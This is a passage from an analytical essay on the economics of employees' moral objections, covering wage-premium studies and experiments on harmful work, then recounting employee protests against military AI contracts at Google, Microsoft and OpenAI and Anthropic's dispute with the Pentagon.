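Most of the Swedish results compare different employers. Krueger and colleagues also examined what happens when one firm's reputation gets worse, using an index from RepRisk, a data company that tracks negative reports about companies from the media, campaign groups and regulators. In years when a firm's index rose, its staff earned about 1.5 percent more than in other years. The difference was 1.9 percent when the analysis followed individual workers instead of firms.

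Of the Swedish results, this one comes closest to testing whether a firm's wage bill rises when it abandons restraint. But the index mixes environmental news with social issues and poor governance, and the earnings include bonuses. Krueger and colleagues point out that staff may have earned more because a scandal made extra work, or because the firm was paying them not to leave. The competition argument predicts payments to keep staff, but extra work would have nothing to do with it.

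Even if the whole increase is due to workers' disapproval, it is small. The company in the first section has 1,000 engineers and can earn $20 million a year from a contract some of them dislike. If the engineers earn $200,000 each, a raise of 1.9 percent would cost the company $3.8 million a year, and a raise of 4.1 percent would cost $8.2 million. Pay would have to rise by 10 percent before the contract stopped being worthwhile.

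### Experiments with job-seekers

An experiment can separate an employer's values from everything else about a job, because the researchers decide which advertisements mention those values. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues ran one in 2022 with Catho, a large Brazilian job-matching website (*Polarizing Corporations*, 2024). Each of 1,206 job-seekers rated 20 invented job postings from 1 to 7. They knew the postings were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Catho would use their ratings to recommend real jobs.

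Colonnelli and colleagues randomly varied the salary, benefits and employer description in job postings. Some postings included a sentence about the company's environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices, and some showed a certificate from an outside organization. On average, either kind of ESG information raised a job's appeal as much as an extra 426 reais a month, which was 10 percent of the participants' mean wage and about 60 percent of the value they placed on being able to work from home.

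College graduates, white participants and people with liberal or moderate politics responded much more strongly than others, and the effect was close to zero among those without a degree. Age and gender made no clear difference. When Colonnelli and colleagues put these preferences into a model of the Brazilian labor market, skilled workers valued a firm's ESG activities at roughly 15 percent of their wage and unskilled workers at about 1 percent.

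Job-seekers seem to like ESG employers more for shared values than because they expect a considerate workplace. Colonnelli and colleagues asked participants what came to mind when they thought about working for such a company. Of the 672 answers that clearly mentioned either shared values or personal benefits such as stability, 92 percent were about values. A statement that the company was financially strong had no effect on the ratings.

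The type of good conduct mattered, which is awkward for the idea that workers will restrain harm in general. Environmental statements had a clear effect, and so did certification as a B Corp, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Statements about social practices or governance had no significant effect on average. The governance statements covered bribery, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers, and bribery harms outsiders as surely as pollution does. (Then again, a company that advertises its policy against bribery may make people wonder why it needs one.)

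Rating a posting is also easier than turning down a salary. The experiment compared a company that advertised good practices with one that did not mention them. No posting described an employer known to do harm, so the experiment cannot show how much more pay people would want to work for one.

Colonnelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,067 Brazilian firms. Of these, 27 percent named attracting and keeping talent as a main benefit of ESG practices, compared with 53 percent that named reputation and brand value. So a minority of managers see recruitment as a main benefit of good conduct.

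*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports experiments with workers on online labor marketplaces. According to Colonnelli and colleagues' summary of this and a later study by Burbano, workers on MTurk and Elance asked for less pay, and were willing to do extra work, when an employer told them about its charitable activities. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) ran a field experiment with data-entry workers in the United States to study how a firm's charitable practices affect who takes a job and how productive they are. They found that people differ in how much they care about such practices, and that this influences which jobs they choose.

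These studies help confirm that an employer's values can affect the labor market. But they are about charity, and a company can give to charity while making its money from something harmful. Someone who will do data entry for slightly lower pay because the employer donates to a good cause might not give up any pay to avoid working for a company that pollutes.

### Would elite engineers give up as much?

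The best-paid AI researchers earn far more than anyone in these experiments, so a percentage measured among Swedish accountants may not apply to them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a superstar. Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026).

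Evidence on highly paid workers is mixed. In Brazil, the most educated job-seekers cared most about ESG. In Sweden, however, the pay gap between sustainable and other sectors was smallest at the top of the wage distribution, at 3.3 percent for the 95th percentile compared with 16.3 percent for the 5th. Swedish IT specialists, probably the closest group to software engineers that Krueger and colleagues examined separately, earned 9.8 percent less in sustainable sectors, a smaller gap than for accountants, lawyers, executives, receptionists or human-resources staff.

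Part of this disagreement may come from measuring the discount as a percentage of pay. A Swedish man at the 90th percentile earned a little over three times as much as one at the 10th, so a smaller percentage of the higher earner's pay could be a similar amount of money. People may give up roughly the same sum to work for a clean employer, whatever they earn. If that were true of AI researchers, the mission discount would be trivial relative to their pay. Akcigit and colleagues put the earnings of the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry at $1.94 million in 2021. A $10,000 discount would be about half a percent of that.

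The opposite is also plausible, because a second $10 million changes a person's life much less than the first. A very rich researcher might turn down an enormous raise to avoid work he or she thinks is wrong. The Swedish data come from people with ordinary salaries, so they can't settle this.

Pay in shares makes a mission discount harder to measure. Suppose a researcher can join a listed company for $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares each year, or a private AI lab for $300,000 in cash and shares with a paper value of $500,000. If the researcher chooses the lab, this looks like a mission discount of 20 percent. But if the researcher expects the lab's shares to double in value, they would value its offer at $1.3 million, and there is no discount. People who believe in a lab's mission may well be optimistic about its shares too, so the two motives would be hard to tell apart.

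The existing studies only partly deal with this. Stern asked whether each offer included stock options and controlled for this, but he did not know how much each person thought the options would be worth. Krueger and colleagues' earnings data generally include shares that employees received as taxable pay, and their result changed little when they left out young firms, whose shares are hardest to value. But probably few of the Swedish employees held shares that could multiply in value the way an AI lab's can.

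Shares also give employees a reason to tolerate harmful conduct if it is profitable. If an engineer holds $2 million of stock and a contract would raise its value by 5 percent, the engineer gains $100,000 from the contract. The engineer would have to value avoiding the harm at more than that for objecting to be worthwhile.

There seems to be no published estimate of the mission discount at a frontier AI lab. Researchers' moves between labs can suggest which employer they prefer, but we can't tell how much pay they gave up without knowing which offers they turned down. Stern's method would suit this market well, because top researchers often have several offers. The survey would need to cover expected share values as well as salaries, and each lab's conduct as well as its publication policy.

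A choice experiment would avoid some of the difficulty with shares, because the experimenters could fix the value of each package. Non, Rohde and colleagues designed one for science and engineering graduates to study how a high-tech company's mission affects the appeal of a job (*Mission of the Company, Prosocial Attitudes and Job Preferences*, 2021). A version for AI researchers could describe two labs that offer the same pay, computing power and freedom to publish, and differ only in whether the lab had agreed to do something the participants thought harmful.

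## Do harmful employers have to pay more, and whom do they attract?

Swiss industries that people regard as immoral, such as tobacco and weapons, pay more for comparable workers than other industries do. Schneider and colleagues put the difference at 7 to 15 percent for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. Like the Swedish pay gap, this could mean either that clean employers pay less than the normal rate or that dirty ones pay more. Schneider and colleagues also ran two experiments, the second of which can distinguish between these explanations.

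### Whose objection sets the price?

In one wage model, the immorality premium equals θm for the marginal worker, where θ is that worker's aversion to immoral work and m is the job's perceived immorality. Only people whose aversion is no greater than the marginal worker's accept the job. The model therefore predicts that immoral work pays more and attracts the people who object to it least.

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a job and could all earn the same salary at a harmless employer. The extra pay they would need to work for a harmful one is spread evenly from zero to $500,000 a year. If the harmful firm has 200 posts, it hires the 200 people who need the least extra pay. The last of them needs $100,000, so the firm pays all 200 that much extra, or $20 million a year in total. A firm with 800 posts has to pay each worker an extra $400,000, or $320 million in total, which is sixteen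 times as much for four times as many workers.

How many people have to accept the harm therefore matters a great deal. A company with 800 engineers can staff a harmful project with the 200 who mind least if engineers object only to working on it themselves. But if they object to working for any company that has such a project, all 800 have to accept it.

If 300 of the 1,000 had no objection at all, the firm with 200 posts would pay no premium.

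Much of the premium goes to people who would take the job for less. The 200 recruits in the first case would accept an extra $50,000 each on average, so half of the $20 million is a windfall. Someone with no objection to the work gets an extra $100,000 a year, and would get $200,000 if a campaign doubled everyone's aversion. Schneider and colleagues point out the perverse effect that people who refuse harmful work on principle raise the pay of those who are happy to do it.

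### Pay in industries with a bad name

The economist Robert Frank looked for such a premium in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), using the salaries of recent Cornell University graduates. According to Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, he found that the moral satisfaction of a job explained more of the differences in pay than gender or education and skills did. They questioned his data because recent graduates have had little time to weigh salary against conscience, and because Cornell's graduates went into many different professions, whose pay differs for many reasons.

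Benedict and colleagues therefore studied 440 business economists who answered a professional association's 1998 salary survey. They asked undergraduates how morally satisfying each sector was and used the answers to sort the sectors into three groups. Economists in the low and middle groups earned more than those in the high group. But 58 of the 84 people in the high group worked at universities. Like the biologists in Stern's study, they may have accepted lower pay for the freedom to do their own research, whatever they thought of banks or manufacturers.

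The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. Economists at for-profit employers earned about 38 percent more on average than those at nonprofit ones, a group that included government. Correcting statistically for people choosing their sector raised the estimated gap to almost 150 percent. But a similar correction in the economist John Goddeeris's study of lawyers shrank the gap between private and public employers. It is hard to rely much on either figure for economists.

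Schneider and colleagues used far more data, comparing wages from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016 with ratings of how immoral each industry was. Before looking at wages, they picked six industries they expected people to condemn: gambling, banking, lending, weapons manufacturing, tobacco manufacturing, and tobacco wholesale. They added 14 others for comparison, and 177 students rated all 20.

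The researchers might have unconsciously picked industries that suited their hypothesis, so they also asked research assistants who did not know the research question to choose 50 industries. A new group of students rated these, as did 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. The two groups' ratings largely agreed.

| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Extra pay per standard deviation of immorality | 95% confidence interval |
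|---|---|---|---|
| The three economists | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Research assistants | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Research assistants | 303 members of the public | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

The estimates control for age, gender, nationality, experience, managerial duties and location, as well as the industry's size and sales. The lower two are more trustworthy because the economists did not choose those industries themselves. But banks and tobacco companies may pay well because they are profitable, or because they hire people with abilities that the survey does not record. Schneider and colleagues had no equivalent of the military test scores that Krueger and colleagues used in Sweden, and they acknowledge that the wage data alone cannot show that immorality causes the higher pay.

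### A market for bad advice

In a laboratory, researchers can make two jobs identical except that one does harm. Schneider and colleagues did this in Zurich in 2017 with 240 participants.

Each participant first played a game that offered money for lying. Participants saw a die roll and reported a number to another player, earning more for higher numbers. If the other player trusted a false report, that player earned nothing, and a donation to the children's charity UNICEF shrank by the price of one malaria treatment. Schneider and colleagues classed the 66 people who lied for gain as "immoral" types and the other 174 as "moral".

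The participants then competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. In each round they stated the lowest wage they would accept. A computer acting as the employers hired those who asked for the least first, and paid everyone it hired the same market wage. The job was to advise an outsider on which of ten options to choose. Nine of the options each earned the outsider a franc and paid for a malaria treatment, while the tenth earned the outsider nothing and took a treatment away.

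In 12 groups, the job was to recommend one of the good options. In the other 28, workers had to recommend the bad option and state in writing that it would save the most children. Outsiders followed the advice 84 percent of the time. After every round, group members saw one another's photographs next to a record of who had worked and what they had earned.

The wage for harmless advice settled near 2.90 francs. Harmful advice paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the difference grew over the rounds, even though people who had refused the work could see others making good money from it. Moral types offered to do the harmful job 62 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for immoral types. As a result, immoral types worked in about three-quarters of the rounds and moral types in half. When the job was harmless, almost everyone wanted it, and the two types asked for about the same pay.

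The refusals also reduced harm. Employers in the harmless markets ended up filling about six jobs a round, while those in the harmful markets filled fewer than four on average. The computer could pay only up to a fixed limit for each job, so some of the harmful jobs became too expensive to fill. A firm that earned more from each job would have paid the higher wage and filled them.

The experiment establishes that moral objections can raise wages, but not by how much in a real career. Refusing cost the students a few francs a round. An engineer may have to turn down far more, but may also have to live with the decision for years. Even among the students who had declined to lie in the first game, only about a fifth never offered to give harmful advice for pay.

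The results have some connection to real job choices. In an online survey several days before the experiment, participants said how willing they were to work for 26 well-known organizations, including Philip Morris, Monsanto, UNICEF and the Red Cross. Those who later lied for money were more willing than the others to work for the organizations that a separate group considered immoral.

### When someone else will do the job anyway

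A worker who turned down the harmful job in the first experiment might have prevented some harm. In 2023 Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 354 participants, in which refusing could not prevent any harm. Each market had four harmful jobs to fill each round, and if the human workers refused or asked for too much pay, computer workers did the jobs.

In the harmful job, the worker sent Americans a false statement that gun violence was an uncommon cause of death among minors. The worker also redirected money from a donation meant for Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association, which opposes restrictions on guns. Only 12 percent of the participants thought it ethical to redirect donations this way.

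The job normally moved 0.60 francs from one group to the other, but a worker could reduce this damage to 0.40 francs by giving up 0.20 francs of pay. The computer workers never did so.

Some markets instead offered a good job, in which the statement was true and the money went from the National Rifle Association to Everytown. Workers in this job could give up 0.20 francs to move 0.60 francs instead of 0.40. In a third set of markets, the job was a harmless task with toy bricks. Anyone who did not get one of the four jobs could earn a small fixed wage for another harmless task.

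Someone who cared only about results had as much reason to take the harmful job as the good one, because both offered the same chance to improve the outcome by 0.40 francs. (Reducing the transfer by 0.20 leaves one group 0.20 better off and the other 0.20 worse off.) A worker might even accept a lower wage for the harmful job to keep a computer from doing it.

Moral types offered to do the harmful job 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for immoral types. Both types offered to do the good job more than 96 percent of the time. Harmful work paid about 0.55 francs more than good work over the whole experiment, and 0.95 francs more, or nearly 60 percent, in the last five rounds. One participant left rather than take part, knowing that this meant giving up a substantial sum and would not change the final donations.

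In the experiment, good work paid no less than the task with toy bricks, and moral types were no keener on good work than immoral types. The whole pay gap between good and harmful work was therefore a premium for harm. This suggests that part of the Swedish gap could come from dirty employers paying above the normal rate. But moving donations around for a few minutes offers little of what might attract someone to a career at a charity, so the experiment may understate how much pay people will give up for good work.

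Schneider and colleagues found that people doing the harmful job paid to reduce the harm about 34 percent of the time, while people doing the good job paid to increase the benefit only 17 percent of the time. They had expected the harmful job to attract people who would do nothing to limit the damage, and immoral types did pay to improve the outcome less often than moral types, in 16 percent of cases compared with 40 percent.

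Workers in the harmful job may have been more generous because they were paid more and could more easily afford it. When the economists adjusted for wages, the difference fell from 17 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. Workers may also have wanted to make up for taking a bad job, or felt that taking a good one entitled them to be selfish. Schneider and colleagues thought of these explanations after seeing the results and present them cautiously.

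The second experiment suggests that many people refuse harmful work because they do not want to be involved in it, even when their refusal changes nothing. Refusals are therefore more common than they would be if everyone calculated the consequences. But this also makes the wage premium depend on how people perceive an employer. Schneider and colleagues warn that a firm may have to pay higher wages merely because people believe it does harm, and that it may save money by improving its image without changing its conduct.

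### Does it help if careful people leave?

If conscientious people avoid a harmful employer, less conscientious people will make its decisions. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a weapons manufacturer that might refuse to sell to conflict areas if its top managers found such sales repugnant enough. But the managers most likely to feel that way are the least likely to work there. People raise the same concern when safety researchers leave AI labs.

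*Joining the Dark Side* (Tait 2022), a master's thesis in economics, models what people would do if they took this objection seriously. Workers in the model care about a cause, such as the health of the forests, whether or not they are personally responsible for harming it. A firm pays its staff for work that damages the cause. Workers who care very little take the job and do the damage. Those who care most may also take it, even though it leaves them worse off, to keep out someone who would do more harm. Those in between stay away because they are unwilling to do the damage but don't care enough to give up a better job elsewhere.

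In Tait's model, a rule limiting how much damage each employee can do may drive out the most altruistic workers, because they then prevent less harm by taking a job a careless person would otherwise hold.

Schneider and colleagues' second experiment came close to the conditions in which Tait's most altruistic workers would take a harmful job. On average, moral types still sought the harmful job less often than immoral types. However, because the experiment divided people into only two types, it could have missed a small group of very altruistic people who took the job to reduce the harm.

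The same results allow a rough estimate of how much harm replacing a worker can do. The costly choice reduced the damage from each job by 0.40 francs, and moral types made it 24 percentage points more often than immoral types across the good and harmful jobs combined. Replacing a moral type with an immoral one would therefore add about 0.10 francs, or 9 percent, to the average damage of 1.06 francs. In a real company, the figure could be much higher for someone whose job is to catch dangerous mistakes. It would be close to zero for an accountant at a tobacco company, who has no influence on how harmful the cigarettes are.

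A firm may also struggle to replace workers who leave. In the illustration with 1,000 qualified people, suppose that 50 of the harmful firm's 200 employees refuse to keep working there at any salary. The firm must hire the next 50 people on the list, the last of whom wants an extra $125,000. If it pays everyone the same premium, its total premium bill rises from $20 million to $25 million. The new recruits mind the harm less than the people who left, but more than anyone who stayed.

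If the harmful conduct brings in $22 million a year, the departures make it unprofitable and the firm has a reason to stop. If it brings in $40 million, the firm continues with a less careful staff. People who resign usually can't know which situation they are in. If their replacements would increase the harm by 9 percent, as in the experiment, leaving would reduce the expected harm only if it had more than about an 8 percent chance of making the firm stop. If the replacements would double the harm, the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

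Replacements may also be less able than the people who left, so the firm could lose money even if it filled every post at the old wage. Neither experiment tested this, because every participant could do the job equally well. Sauermann and Roach found that more able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, but nobody has shown that they also want more to work for a harmful employer. Less able staff could also cause more accidents, so some of the losses may fall on people outside the firm.

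### Boycotts by workers, customers and investors

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares two ways of putting pressure on a company that pollutes. One is exit, in which investors sell their shares or customers stop buying the company's products. The other is voice, in which shareholders vote to make the company clean up. The paper concludes that voice generally works better if most investors care about other people even slightly.

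In their model, a firm can prevent harm worth h by spending d. Each person gives other people's welfare a weight λ between zero and one, where zero is complete selfishness. Suppose a cleanup costs $60 million and prevents $100 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $60 if it cleans up, while the rest of the world gains about $40 million overall. If this person had the deciding vote, a λ of 0.0000015 would be enough for them to vote for the cleanup.

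Exit requires much more of people. When responsible investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy them, which partly offsets the effect. The same happens when responsible customers stop buying a product. Only people with a high enough λ will take part, and if even the most responsible are unwilling to bear most of the cost of the cleanup, nobody will.

These results do not apply directly to workers, because the model has no labor costs. The case for voice also does not apply to employee petitions, because shareholders win in the model through a binding vote. Broccardo and colleagues say they did not study complaints by workers or customers.

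They do discuss worker boycotts informally, and expect that in a competitive labor market these would work much like customer boycotts. Selfish workers will work for any firm and responsible ones only for clean firms, so dirty firms have to pay more. Some firms will then clean up, and the number depends on how quickly wages rise as dirty firms try to hire more people.

In the illustration with 1,000 qualified people, suppose four firms have 200 posts each, and any of them can earn an extra $50 million a year from harmful conduct. The harmful firms all recruit from the same list, so each one's wage bill depends on how many other firms are also harmful.

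| Firms engaging in harmful conduct | Extra pay per worker | Cost to each harmful firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| 2 | $200,000 | $40 million |
| 3 | $300,000 | $60 million |
| 4 | $400,000 | $80 million |

Two firms will engage in the conduct, because a third would have to pay $60 million to earn $50 million. Competition for workers has halved the number of harmful firms but can't reduce it further. The two firms that refrain leave more of the unconcerned workers for the other two, which keeps the premium at $200,000. The result also depends on harmless jobs that pay equally well being available elsewhere.

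Broccardo and colleagues think a boycott by workers could succeed where one by customers fails, especially if the workers are highly qualified. Many products have close substitutes and plenty of potential buyers, but a firm may struggle to attract more people with a rare skill, however much it offers to pay.

They also consider a single dominant employer, which can either remain dirty and hire from a smaller pool or pay for the cleanup and hire from everyone. If enough people would refuse to work for it while it is dirty, the employer will clean up. The boycotters then give up nothing, because they can take jobs there after all. Workers have the most leverage in this case, but only if the employer believes they would refuse.

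In Broccardo and colleagues' model, people act only if their action is likely to change the outcome, and an individual worker's action rarely is. Suppose leaving a dirty firm would cost an engineer $50,000 a year and raise the chance of the $60 million cleanup by one in 10,000. The expected gain to the world is only $4,000, so even an engineer who cared about strangers' welfare as much as their own would stay.

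Such people may also abandon a boycott once it has worked. Broccardo and colleagues note that after some firms have cleaned up, boycotters will be tempted to buy cheaper dirty products again. In a labor market, workers would be tempted by the higher pay at a dirty firm. An employer that expects them to give in has less reason to take the threat of a boycott seriously. Others can usually find out where someone works more easily than what they buy, so workers may find it somewhat harder than shoppers to abandon a boycott.

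Both problems are smaller if people refuse harmful work because they do not want to be part of it, as many did in Schneider and colleagues' second experiment. These people have a reason to refuse even if they think it will change nothing, and even after other firms have cleaned up. Broccardo and colleagues accept that people may think this way about products such as tobacco. But they point out that most investors have no moral objection to companies that emit carbon dioxide and would simply like them to emit less. Engineers who see a harm that way are more likely to weigh whether leaving would change anything, and more likely to stay.

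A successful boycott may not make society better off. Broccardo and colleagues show that boycotts can push firms into a cleanup that costs more than the harm it prevents, because people's choice to join doesn't depend in any simple way on whether society benefits. Similarly, scarce workers who feel strongly about a firm's work could make it give up work that does more good than harm.

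## Have employee protests stopped companies from taking military contracts?

Employee protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018. Since then, protests at Microsoft and Google have failed to stop other military contracts, and a contract that OpenAI staff protested was softened but not dropped. Few people resigned in any of these cases.

### How Google left Project Maven

Google won the Maven work in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Google was to build software that labeled cars, buildings and people in military drone video. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon wanted the software to help target bombing strikes against the Islamic State, and Google used the contractor to conceal its role. The Intercept and another news site, Gizmodo, revealed the contract in March 2018, so most employees had no chance to object for the first six months.

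Google replied that its software had only non-offensive uses and would save lives. In April more than 4,000 employees, about 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the letter to Pichai. They asked him to cancel the contract at once and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." Kate Conger, who covered the dispute for Gizmodo, said in PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account* that some of them opposed any military work, while others feared that a computer would one day decide whether to carry out a strike.

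About a dozen people resigned in May. Digital Trends reported that they objected to the use of AI in drone warfare and also complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen.

On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven," according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Google therefore met each of the protesters' demands only partly, since it finished the existing contract and did not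 rule out all military work.

### Was Google afraid of losing its staff?

Resignations could plausibly have cost Google more than it earned from Maven. Google executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. If a fifth of such revenue is profit, and losing an engineer costs $300,000 in recruiting, training and delayed work, the dozen resignations cost Google $3.6 million, twice the profit on the original contract. On the same assumptions, the larger business would have earned $50 million a year, and about 170 engineers would have had to leave each year to outweigh that profit, equal to only 4 percent of the people who signed the protest letter.

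The arithmetic fits the fear of an employee rebellion that Wakabayashi and Shane reported, but Google had other reasons to give way. Conger obtained emails in which executives discussed at length how the public would see the project, but said much less about whether it was ethical. More than 700 academics had signed their own letter against it. Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company, which could mean backlash from employees, the public or both. Pressure from employees is hard to separate from public pressure because a bad reputation also makes recruiting harder.

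Google's pursuit of another military contract suggests that managers did not expect staff to leave over military work in general. When Greene announced the end of Google's work on Maven, her division was still competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars. Google withdrew from the competition in October 2018. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

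Google would probably have renewed its Project Maven contract if its employees had not protested. The protests turned a small contract into a long-running news story and gave managers reason to worry about recruitment. Nobody outside the company knows how much each affected the decision.

Amazon and Microsoft took over the Pentagon's drone work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. By March 2026 the US military was using a later Maven system, built by the data-analysis company Palantir and running on Anthropic's model Claude, in its war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Google itself stayed out of targeting work for several years, as some employees had wanted, but the protests seem to have done little to stop the military from using AI this way, beyond perhaps delaying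 it.

### Microsoft's headset and Project Nimbus

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens augmented-reality headset for the US Army. The Army wanted to make soldiers more lethal and better informed. In February 2019 employees wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and president, Brad Smith, asking them to cancel the contract. Dozens of people signed the letter at first, and a few hundred at most eventually did, in a company of more than 130,000.

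Nadella refused within days, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Smith had offered a compromise the previous autumn, when he wrote that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to another project.

The offer to let employees move to another team makes objections much less disruptive for an employer, which can then staff a military project with the people who mind least. The Microsoft protesters replied that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help surgeons and architects. Those engineers could change teams, but the Army would still use what they had made.

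Microsoft kept the contract, and technical problems damaged the project far more than the protest did. In 2021 the Army agreed to spend up to $21.9 billion on headsets over ten years, but soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea. In 2025 Microsoft handed the program over to Anduril, a weapons start-up.

Google's managers were also less accommodating in the dispute over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, about 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter opposing the contract. They feared that Israel would use the technology to surveil Palestinians. Google has said that the contract does not cover highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence.

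In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organizers' count. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told the remaining staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

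Google fired 50 people over a protest, which suggests it was not afraid of losing them. It evidently thought it could replace them, or that tolerating sit-ins would do more harm than losing them. The firings also made protest riskier for everyone who stayed. A month later, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly one in twenty of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations, but it did not.

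### Google drops its pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change in a blog post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" amid growing geopolitical complexity, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026). They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

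Google's pledge had been company policy, which managers could rewrite whenever they liked. Besley and Ghatak raised this problem of commitment. An engineer who turned down other jobs in 2019 because of Google's principles could not make the company keep them in 2025.

A year later the Pentagon was negotiating to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that Google would have to trust the military, because classified networks are cut off from the internet and the company could not check how its models were used, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

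The signatories published their letter on Monday, April 27, 2026. Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan that nothing in it obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

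Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the contract the next day, according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. In a memo, the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to.

Resignations and a union campaign at Google did not change its AI contract with the Pentagon. In June, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform, Mayrhofer, resigned and accused management of having lost its moral compass (WireByte, *Google Director Resigns Over Pentagon AI Contracts, Citing Moral Concerns*, 2026). He had accepted Google's offer in 2017, and complained that top managers now made decisions like this one without any debate inside the company (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). In July, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also resigned.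 OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) lists his reasons as ethical concerns and the failure of his efforts inside the company to get safeguards. DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for a union (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

### Why did the second protest have less effect?

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had made it harder for workers to organize. She thought companies wanted to spend the money on AI instead, and believed it might even replace engineers. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces made organizing harder.

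The 2026 letter also drew fewer signatures. A week after the deal, about 1,000 people had signed at a company that had grown to nearly 200,000, or about 0.5 percent of the staff. That was a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. The number may understate opposition, because some employees had not heard of the letter. But managers could reasonably conclude that most of the workforce would tolerate the deal.

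Layoffs are a less convincing explanation for the people Google would find hardest to replace. Curi (2026) pointed out in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top AI researchers were still extremely scarce and that some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They had bargaining power. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* of spending months asking senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to take a stand on military AI, and nearly all declined.

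Someone who did want to leave had few places to go, because among the leading American labs only Anthropic had refused similar terms.

Refusing military work had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked only its chances of winning more of that work. By April 2026 its managers had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from defense contractors as well. Suppose a company could earn $20 million from a contract and sees a 10 percent chance that refusing it would also lose the company $500 million in other business. Refusing would then lose the company $70 million on average instead of $20 million, so staff objections would have to cost it three and a half times as much to change its mind.

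### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

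Amodei's objections were narrower than those of many Maven protesters. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life.

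The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use the technology. One defense official claimed that the Pentagon asked Amodei whether Claude could help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile, and that he replied that officials could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

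Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline pass on February 27, 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply chain risk. The formal letter arrived on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) maintained that the label covered only work done directly under defense contracts, which would leave most customers unaffected.

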